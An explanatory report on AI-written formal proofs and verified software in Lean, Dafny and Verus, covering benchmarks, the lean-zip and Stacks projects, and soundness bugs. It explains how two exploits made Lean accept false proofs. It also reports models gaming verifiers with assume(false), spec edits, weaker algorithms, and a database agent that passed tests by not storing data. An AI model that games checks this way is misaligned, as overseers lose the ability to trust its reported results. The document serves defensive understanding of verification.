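The definitions also have to work in situations that their authors did not have in mind. For example, the equation x² + y² = 1 describes a circle over the real numbers, and a definition of "curve" that covered only real numbers would be enough for a theorem about circles. But a number theorist may want the solutions in fractions, such as x = 3/5 and y = 4/5. Algebraic geometers use a more general object, called a scheme, that covers both cases and many others. Schemes are much harder to define, but a theorem about them does not need a new proof for every number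 system.

Definitions from different sources must also fit together. Some of the books FormaTheoria used defined the same object in two equivalent ways, and Lean would not treat the two definitions as interchangeable until someone proved them equivalent. Other books used one name for two different objects. The system therefore locked each definition after approval, and only a specialised "reconciler" agent could change it, provided that everything built on it still worked. In *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (2026), Testa, who worked on FormaTheoria, calls choosing useful lemmas and abstractions "still more of an art than an automated process".

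Guaranteed safe AI would need something similar for science. A model of how a drug affects the heart might use a blood concentration calculated by a model of the kidneys, and both models would have to define that concentration the same way and use the same units. An error in a shared definition would affect every safety certificate that used it. In this respect, writing the Stacks library is closer to what science would need than proving the classification is. But the agents translated an unusually careful text that spells out its assumptions and dependencies, and few sciences have one. Proving thousands of theorems about schemes is also good evidence that the definition of a scheme is right. Just as many theorems could be proved about a kidney model with the wrong filtration rate, and only measurements would reveal the mistake.

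People have not yet reviewed most of the Stacks library. Axiom divides it into StacksCore, which people have compared with the original and brought up to Mathlib's standards, and StacksFrontier, which AI agents wrote and nobody has reviewed in this way. Lean checks the proofs in both. A social-media post by 知识引力场 (2026), *AI写出1600万行数学代码*, puts the share that people have reviewed closely at about 0.2%. The post is a weak source, but no better figure is available. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, similarly warns that people still need to check that its statements are faithful.

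Some of Lean's most experienced users doubt that unreviewed code on this scale is worth much. Shortly before Axiom's two releases, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the value of formalising well-established theorems lies in what people can do with the result. Their example was the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, for which Math Inc. had produced an AI-written proof. Mathematicians already working on the problem tried to clean up the code, then decided it was easier to discard it and write their own, still with help from AI. Axiom is asking volunteers to review StacksFrontier and move code into StacksCore, and hopes that much of it will eventually reach Mathlib. Four maintainers review every contribution.

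## OpenAI's 2026 papers, the Lean bugs and what a check leaves open

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers with an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems in mathematics. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Few mathematicians could check so many papers by hand, so readers had to decide how much to trust the code. Researchers had recently found several ways to make Lean accept false theorems.

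### Results and retractions

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model attempted about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By their count, 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

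In one of the most important results, OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2, but mathematicians had previously excluded them only from a thin sliver of the strip. The new bound implies that the number of primes up to x differs from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8), a much smaller error than in the strong prime number theorem that Gauss formalised. The Lean statement has only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so an expert can quickly check what it means.

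Other results are harder to assess. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers is to determine whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's 62-page answer depends on two other new papers in the release, and a mistake in either could undermine it.

Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who had checked the Fermat proof, attributes three retractions to a sign error. None of those papers had Lean code, and a complete Lean proof would have exposed the error.

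A separate release on 26 October included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. OpenAI's model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. Even so, OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

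### Buzzard's four questions

In November, Buzzard published a guide on Xena to claims that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. He recommends asking four questions, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises in this order:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

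Buzzard illustrates the first question with his miswritten version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which omits the condition that a, b and c are positive. Lightly adapted, it reads:

```lean
def fermat_miswritten : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The statement is false because ℕ includes zero. The code still compiles, since `def` names the statement without asserting that it is true.

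Suppose an AI system submits a project with this as its main theorem. An expert asking the first question should notice the missing condition. If the expert misses it, the second question would usually expose the problem, since an honest attempt to prove a false statement will not compile. A proof containing `sorry` or an invented axiom would compile, but the third question would reveal it. A proof that exploited a kernel bug could get past the first three questions, and only a second kernel without the same bug would reject it.

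The last three questions help here only because the statement is false. They cannot detect a true theorem weaker than the one in the paper, and OpenAI's release contains some of these. Buzzard found that for around 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalisations were complete.

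In one of these papers, OpenAI presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself, but someone who saw only that the code compiled might think Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

A December result raises the same issue. OpenAI released six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but differ from the standard sphere in their smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on them. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. One example is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist,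 which that proof does not establish.

Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks, about twice the number of crucial lines behind the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard had no reason to think that OpenAI's code would fail any of his tests, but for many of the papers, nobody had yet run them all.

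Artificial Wasteland, a small website, used the four questions to check 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. Two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved, which the kernels could not have detected. The sample is small, and the site audited itself.

### The kernel bug behind a false Collatz "disproof"

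The Collatz procedure halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a bogus disproof in Lean, written with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and the independent kernel nanoda accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how it worked.

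The bug involved inductive types, which programmers define by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, might be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is nested because trees appear inside an existing type, the list. To process a nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that its contents never used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. An attacker could put an invalid expression there and use it to prove `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and from that the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

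Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. They later made the kernel check these parameters more strictly and added the exploit to the public tests for Lean kernels.

Nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but the version Kumar used accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report, after someone else reported it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developer had ported that part of the code from it.

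De Moura names no established theorem that depended on the bug. An ordinary proof could not have triggered it by accident, because Lean's usual front end rejects the invalid expression before it reaches the kernel. An attacker needs metaprogramming (code that runs while Lean processes a file) to send the definition directly to the kernel. The nanoda check and Buzzard's search for suspicious code further protect the Fermat proof.

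### Two versions of one string function

Trail of Bits, a security company, published a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that exploited a flaw outside the kernel. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to experiment with code review.

Some functions in Lean have two versions. The kernel uses a logical definition, while a running program uses faster compiled code. A tactic called `native_decide` lets a proof rely on the compiled result. This is safe only if the two versions always agree, and they disagreed for a function that extracts part of a string. Trail of Bits used the disagreement as follows:

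1. Take the string "a truly marvelous proof" and ask for a one-byte slice at an enormous position, far beyond its end.
2. By the logical definition, the slice is empty.
3. The compiled code returns the whole original string.
4. The empty string therefore equals a non-empty string, which is a contradiction, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows.

Lean's editor showed the blue check marks that normally indicate a proved theorem. But `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and a fourth whose name included `native_decide`. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each compiled result that a `native_decide` proof accepts, and in this case that axiom was false.

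About 90 minutes after the report, a Lean developer proposed a fix for part of the problem, an unsafe memory access. The team merged it about three hours after the report, and another developer corrected the mismatch after five days. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. It could not have affected the real Fermat proof, because Anthropic had confirmed that the final theorem used only the standard axioms. Trail of Bits found no genuine result that relied on the mismatch.

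### What each defence covers

Lean's developers recommend different checks for honest mistakes and deliberate deception. The table shows how three of these checks perform against the two exploits and the more common problem of a mismatched statement.

| Check | Fermat string trick | Collatz kernel exploit | Statement weaker than the paper's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing axioms | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
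| Comparator with the official kernel | Detects it | Missed it before the fix | Detects it only if a person supplies the right statement |
| Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda as well | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it only if a person supplies the right statement |

A theorem's list of axioms can change harmlessly, as long as every axiom on it is standard. In Artificial Wasteland's example, a one-line theorem about even numbers used two of the three standard axioms in Lean 4.35 and all three in Lean 4.36. Nobody had edited the file, but the newer version of Lean used a different library proof for one step.

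A malicious program running inside Lean can even add a theorem without sending its proof to the kernel. The tool lean4checker guards against this by sending the stored proofs through the kernel again, but it cannot protect a computer that the program has already taken over. Tactics can do anything an ordinary program can, so just building an untrusted project is risky.

Comparator's sandbox limits what such code can do to the rest of the computer. Comparator then exports the finished proof to a file and checks it outside the sandbox. This prevented attackers from exploiting another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), an attacker could exploit that bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. The Collatz bug could defeat Comparator, according to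 the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), because the invalid expression was part of the proof itself and was exported with it.

Comparator also protects against misleading notation. An imported library could give a familiar symbol an unusual meaning, so that a theorem about `+` would not be about ordinary addition. With Comparator, people write the trusted statement in an environment without the untrusted code, so that code can't change what the statement's symbols mean.

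Researchers disagree about how much independent kernels help. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who developed Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Isabelle does not need to store proofs for later checking because its programming language ensures that only the kernel can create theorems. He argues that storing full proofs uses a lot of memory and leads developers to put too much into the kernel, which makes bugs more likely.

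De Moura replied that the Collatz exploit needed two different bugs in two programs. He also said that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second kernel can help, although the mistakes were found by a deliberate search, not because someone had believed a false theorem. Stored proofs are also valuable when an AI system might be hostile, because people can check them on a computer that has never run the system's code. Paulson's complaint about complexity is still reasonable, and Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel's logic. A model rewarded for accepted proofs may exploit a flawed checker instead of proving the theorem, although at the time of *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try this in Lean without explicit instructions.

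Since version 4.35, Lean has included the command `lake check`, which rechecks a project inside a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also uses four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). These checks do not yet work at the scale of the largest AI-written projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

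One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, as long as standard set theory is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz exploit, but not bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche's code into a program. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so relying on the proof still requires some trust in that kernel. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians and programmers used con-leche to check it.

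Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The specification was unusually clear because logicians had long known what it means for a proof system to be consistent. Mario Carneiro had also worked out a mathematical model of Lean's logic for the proof to follow.

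## Writing verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Unlike con-leche, most software has no ready-made definition of correctness, so somebody has to write one before an AI system can produce a verified program. By 2025, language models could often write short programs together with their proofs, and in 2026 agents began to do this for whole libraries. Published success rates range from below 10% to above 90%, partly because some benchmarks require the model to do more of the work than others.

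### A loop and its proof

The `Max` method in the first section needed no hints, but a method with a loop usually does. This one, adapted from *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```dafny
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var k := 0;
  total := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
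    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
  assert k == n;
}
```

A person usually supplies the specification, which consists of the `requires` clause (the precondition) and the `ensures` clause (the postcondition). The model writes everything between the outer braces, including the `invariant` and `assert` lines, which are hints for the solver and do nothing when the program runs.

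An invariant is a fact that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Dafny needs invariants because the loop may run any number of times, and the solver cannot try every case. It checks three things instead:

1. The invariants hold at the start. Both k and the total are 0, and the precondition guarantees that 0 ≤ n.
2. Each pass preserves them. If the total is k(k + 1)/2, adding k + 1 makes it (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the next value of k.
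3. They imply the postcondition once the loop stops. At that point k is at least n, and the first invariant says it is at most n, so k = n.

Dafny also confirms that the loop stops, since n − k shrinks on every pass. If the model left out the second invariant, Dafny would have no information about the total after the loop and would reject a correct program. Dafny would also reject the program if the person left out the precondition, this time correctly, because for n = −3 the method returns 0 and the formula gives 3.

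As with `Max`, a weak postcondition would let a useless method pass. If the person had written only `ensures total >= n`, the model could replace the whole body with `total := n;`. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they can also raise benchmark scores.

The original postcondition contains a formula that the model could copy straight into the code, with no loop. That would be a good solution here. But Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* that some specifications in existing benchmarks simply repeat an algorithm. A model that solves one of those has not shown that it could find the algorithm itself.

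### How much the model has to write

Benchmarks differ in how much of a file like this they delete before giving it to the model.

| Task | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding proof hints | Specification and code | Invariants and assertions |
| Vericoding | Specification | Code and proof |
| Writing the specification too | A description or an ordinary program | Specification, code and proof |

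DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs, tests only whether a system can write the hints Dafny needs to verify them. Breen and colleagues built AxDafny, which returns Dafny's error messages to a language model and allows up to 20 attempts. It verified 92.7% of the DafnyBench programs. They also turned 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny specifications. For these, AxDafny had to write the code as well as the hints, and it solved 56.4%, including 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones. The competition problems are harder than most of DafnyBench, so having to write the code explains only part of the lower score.

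### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues coined "vericoding" to contrast with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal description and nobody proves anything about it. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus.

The researchers took many of the tasks from collections of verified programs, deleting the code and proofs. Others came from Python exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries such as NumPy, and language models wrote the formal specifications for these. Language models then translated specifications among the three languages, using the verifiers' error messages to repair failed attempts. Another model compared each translation with its source. After removing tasks that did not compile or failed quality checks, the researchers had 10,868 left.

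Nine models attempted the tasks, usually with five tries each, and saw the verifier's errors between tries.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |

The first row gives the widely quoted figures. A developer using only one model would have achieved at best the results in the second row (with Claude Opus 4.1 for Dafny and GPT-5 for Verus and Lean).

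The same caution applies to the paper's most striking trend, a rise from 68% to 96% on DafnyBench in just over a year. DafnyBench tests the easier task of adding hints, and the 96% again combines results from several models. The best single-model score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89%, which is still rapid progress. Breen and colleagues describe AxDafny's 92.7% as 6.5 percentage points above the strongest earlier result, but their comparison leaves out that 89%.

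Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it must account for Rust's fixed-size integers, whereas Dafny's integers can be arbitrarily large. A Rust version of `SumTo` that used signed 32-bit integers would overflow at n = 65,536, so Verus would reject it unless the specification excluded inputs that large. Verus is also newer, and models' training data contains less of it.

Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' Lean training was mostly mathematics, with few programs. The Lean average also includes 603 tasks that use a new Lean feature, and the models together solved only 7.6% of those. Without them, the average would be about a third. It already excludes 4,006 other Lean tasks with weaker specifications, and the models together solved 42% of those.

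Models sometimes tried to bypass verification, for instance by writing `assume(false)`, which makes a verifier accept anything after it. An automatic check rejected these attempts and stopped models from editing the specification. The researchers also read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the proof was valid but the specification didn't properly capture the intended task.

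Verus had the most translation problems. Some of its specifications relied on helper functions that returned a default value without computing anything. For example, a task might ask for the sum of two binary numbers and use a helper to convert a string of bits into a number. If the helper always returns 0, the requirement becomes 0 = 0 + 0, which any string of bits satisfies.

### The same 77 algorithms in three languages

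The vericoding benchmark uses different tasks in each language, so its scores cannot show how much of the gap between Dafny and Lean comes from the languages themselves. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using matching specifications, written by experts, for 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The best-known models did much worse on it than the vericoding figures would suggest.

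| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash: verifier accepts | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash: also passes review | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex: verifier accepts | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex: also passes review | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

These scores are for single models, so they are best compared with the vericoding benchmark's single-model scores of 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%. The remaining gap is partly due to harder problems. For example, a red-black tree stores sorted data and colours each node red or black. Every path from the top to the bottom must pass the same number of black nodes, which keeps the tree shallow and searches fast. It is fairly easy to prove that one small rearrangement keeps the data in order, but proving that inserting an item preserves the colour rule requires reasoning about the whole tree. Models rarely managed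 this kind of proof.

The review also lowers the scores. A language model checks whether each accepted program uses the requested algorithm, because a specification for sorting, for example, cannot distinguish a fast method from a slow one. Some models wrote a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as a structure for merging groups without the shortcut that makes it fast. Bursuc and colleagues would have counted these programs as successes. The review also rejected outright cheating, which their checks would have caught too, so the figures do not show how much each cause lowers the scores.

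Dafny was still easier than Verus and Lean when the problems were identical. Gemini 3 Flash soon stopped making syntax errors in Dafny and used its remaining attempts to fix the logic, nearly tripling its success rate over 15 rounds of repair. In Verus it kept making syntax and type errors, and in Lean it often cited theorems that do not exist. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the specifications the same made some of them unnatural for Lean, which may have slightly lowered the Lean scores.

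On some of the hardest tasks, the experts also tested the specifications by proving in Lean that each clause was satisfiable and that dropping it would let unwanted programs pass. For instance, without the clause requiring a sort's output to be a rearrangement of its input, a program could return any sorted list and pass. These proofs show that every clause is needed, though a necessary clause could still be missing.

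Specifications often leave out running time, so a verified program can still be too slow. This was true of AxDafny's verified programs, which Breen and colleagues compiled to Python and ran on the original competition tests. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. All the others ran out of time or memory, partly because Dafny produces slow Python, and none gave a wrong answer.

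### Whole projects

Real software consists of many functions that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, gives an agent one of 43 Lean projects adapted from existing software in Python, Dafny, Verus and Rocq. The projects range from data structures to blockchain protocols and contain 2,705 specifications in all. The agent has 90 minutes to write every function and prove every specification in its project.

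GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects in August 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Both developers now have newer models, so current agents would probably do better.

GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 63% of the projects. The specifications it failed to prove tended to need several layers of supporting lemmas. The other runs succeeded 84% of the time on specifications that GPT-5.5 had proved without a helper lemma, but only about half the time on those where its proof had used a chain of four or more. In almost every completed project, the agent had to devise a shared library of lemmas and keep it working as the code changed.

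Letting agents write their own code sometimes made the proofs easier. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler but slower one and proved all 250 specifications. With the original code, the same agents proved 201. In other cases, an agent that could complete the proofs for existing code failed when it also had to write the code.

Ye and colleagues cite CoqStoq, a large collection of Rocq theorems from existing projects. Like most earlier project-level benchmarks, it provides the code and requires only the proof, so it cannot measure this interaction.

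Vero also lets agents prove that a task is impossible because a specification contradicts itself or another one. This revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed, but it can't detect specifications that demand too little. For example, one specification in the benchmark requires a newly opened bank account to have a balance of zero, which a program could satisfy while deleting everyone else's account. The projects that came from Python had no formal specifications, so Ye and colleagues constrained each function with several. People still had to judge whether those were enough.

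### Asking the model for the specification

Stanford's *VeriBench* tests whether agents can make that judgement themselves. In each of its 884 tasks, the agent is given a Python program and has to write a Lean version, tests, and theorems about what the program should do. A language model then estimates how much of a reference set of theorems the agent's theorems cover.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the Codex agent produced Lean files that always compiled, but their theorems covered only about 10% of the reference. With Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code also produced files that always compiled, and their theorems covered just under 10%. Many theorems had `sorry` in place of a proof, and others were true of almost any program.

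In one of the security tasks, a Python function copies data into a buffer after checking that the data will fit. An agent might prove that the function returns the copied data but miss the reason for the check. The reference theorem states that whenever the copy succeeds, the data is no longer than the buffer. This is still not a full specification, because a function that refused every copy would satisfy it. A full specification would also require the copy to succeed whenever the data fits.

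The exact scores deserve some caution. Many theorems in the reference files also lack proofs, and in a separate audit, an AI reviewer's scores correlated only moderately with human scores (about 0.61). The models are older than those tested on Vero. But these problems are too small to explain the gap between files that compile and files that state the right properties.

According to *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks, divides the work into four steps: writing a specification, checking that it is equivalent to another specification, writing the code and proving the code correct. VERINA, another Lean benchmark, also covers specifications, code and proofs. Its developers used tests to check their specifications, but Zhao and colleagues note that the company Harmonic later reported errors in 10% of the benchmark.

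A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one, according to de Moura's *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). A person and an AI system write the slow program together, and the AI system then writes the fast one and proves that both always give the same result. This works well for sorting or compression, where people can easily recognise a correct program. It would help much less with a requirement such as "never give harmful advice", since nobody can write even a slow program that correctly decides whether advice is harmful.

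### Where Claude succeeded and failed at Galois

Benchmarks provide a finished specification or a reference to aim for, but in a real project, definitions and theorems change as people discover that they do not work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes such a project from 2025, in which a researcher at the company used Claude Code to formalise a paper he had co-written. The paper gives rules for proving that in a concurrent program, where several threads run at once, each thread does only what it has permission to do.

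The researcher had Claude write a plan, then told it to carry out one stage at a time, stating theorems with `sorry` first and proving them later. He wrote almost no Lean himself. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines of Lean, nearly half of them proofs.

Claude occasionally completed a large task at the first attempt, but more often it made a reasonable start and needed a few corrections. It was good at fixing errors that Lean reported, and it improved noticeably when the researcher installed a tool that let it inspect unfinished proofs. When a theorem turned out to be false because of an earlier choice of data type, Claude replaced the type and repaired the code that depended on it, but only on its second attempt and under close supervision.

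Changes to central definitions also caused some of Claude's worst failures, in which it repeatedly tried similar fixes. Its rarest mistakes wasted the most time. Claude would misunderstand a concept, write definitions that Lean accepted, and record the misunderstanding in comments that it later relied on. Only someone who knew the theory could spot these errors. Because of them, the researcher thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. He also trusted the result less than an expert's work. Lean had checked the theorems, but more than half the code was definitions, which someone would have to read carefully.

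### lean-zip

Within months, agents were working with much less supervision. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean development team had Claude rewrite zlib, a compression library embedded in countless systems, in Lean. De Moura writes that it needed minimal human guidance and no special training in theorem proving. Claude first wrote a readable version of the program, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. With shorter names, the main one is:

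```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Claude's proof shows that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data, at every compression level. Testing could not establish this because there are far too many possible inputs to check. The size limit comes from how Claude built the proof, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

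The theorem is easy to read and states what users care about most, but a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that `compress` did not produce. The project has other theorems about parts of the format, and the tests check that the program behaves like zlib, but someone told only that lean-zip was "proved correct" could easily expect more than the main theorem guarantees.

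The proof also made it safer to let agents speed up the program. After each change, Lean checked whether the theorem still held, and benchmarks measured whether the new version was faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that by July, lean-zip could compress a 212 MB collection of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust library. Some other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory. Lorica contrasts this work with a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, in a version that still passed its tests.

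In April, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described the blogger kirancodes's attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the tests would not know the code had been verified. After about 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, and it called the program "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed".

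It did find two bugs. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, and no theorems covered that part. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes could make lean-zip try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first checks the stated size against the size of the file.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra space for bookkeeping. If n was the largest number a 64-bit computer can represent, the sum was too large to represent and wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but allowed the program to write far more. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. Claude's theorems did not cover the runtime because it is part of lean-zip's trusted base.

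## Crash-freedom proofs for code from 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 existing open-source libraries. These proofs are about machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, so they cover everything the compiler put into the program, whereas the theorems about lean-zip left out Lean's runtime. But the new proofs establish much less about what each program does, since the main theorems show only that it finishes without crashing or misusing memory.

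Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the usual defences are no longer enough because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. Verification used to take experts years, but this project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Theorem's founders, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, helped write Anthropic's post. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* describes Gross as an expert in programming-language theory who had already put verified code into large-scale use.

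### What a fuzz test checks

Fuzzing, the method used to attack lean-zip, requires a way to feed inputs to a program and a way to notice when something goes wrong. A short function called a harness supplies the inputs. In this invented example, the first function belongs to a library and the second is the harness:

```c
void print_name(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  char name[16];
  if (size < 1) return;
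  size_t n = data[0];                  // stated length of the name
  if (n > 16 || n > size - 1) return;  // too long, or data missing
  for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) name[i] = data[i + 1];
  name[n] = 0;                         // marks the end of the name
  puts(name);
}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  print_name(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

The first byte of the input gives the length of a name, and the name follows. The fuzzer calls the harness repeatedly with different bytes.

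`print_name` has a bug. Its buffer has 16 places, numbered 0 to 15. A name of exactly 16 characters fills them all, and the zero that marks the end of the name goes into place 16, outside the buffer.

One misplaced zero may do no visible harm, so testers compile the program with sanitizers. *Tips for more effective fuzz testing with AFL++* (2025) calls these "a kind of automatically-inserted assertions", which are checks that stop the program if some condition is false. With a sanitizer that checks memory addresses, a fuzzer would soon catch this bug, because any input of at least 17 bytes that starts with the number 16 triggers it.

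Other bugs are harder to notice, even when the fuzzer runs the faulty code. By default, the same sanitizer fills only the first 4 KiB of newly reserved memory with a test pattern. If a program reserves more than that and searches it for a string's terminating zero before storing anything there, it will almost certainly find a stray zero after the first 4 KiB and keep running. This default hid a number of bugs from the programmer until he changed it.

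A fuzzer also cannot try every input, since the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Modern fuzzers concentrate on inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they can still miss a bug for years if triggering it requires several unlikely values at once.

### Turning the test into a theorem

A fuzz test already contains most of a specification. The harness fixes how the program is used, and the sanitizers and assertions define failure. To get a theorem, Anthropic and Theorem replaced the fuzzer's sample of inputs with every input below a size limit. In simplified notation:

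$$\forall x,\quad |x| < 64\ \text{MB}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{every run of } P \text{ on } x \text{ in } M \text{ exits normally}$$

P is the compiled program, including the harness and the library code it calls. M is a mathematical model of the computer. "Exits normally" means the program finishes without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Taken literally, the definition also rules out running forever.

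The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so they already had harnesses. The researchers converted the harnesses into formal specifications automatically, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then wrote the proofs for Rocq's kernel to check.

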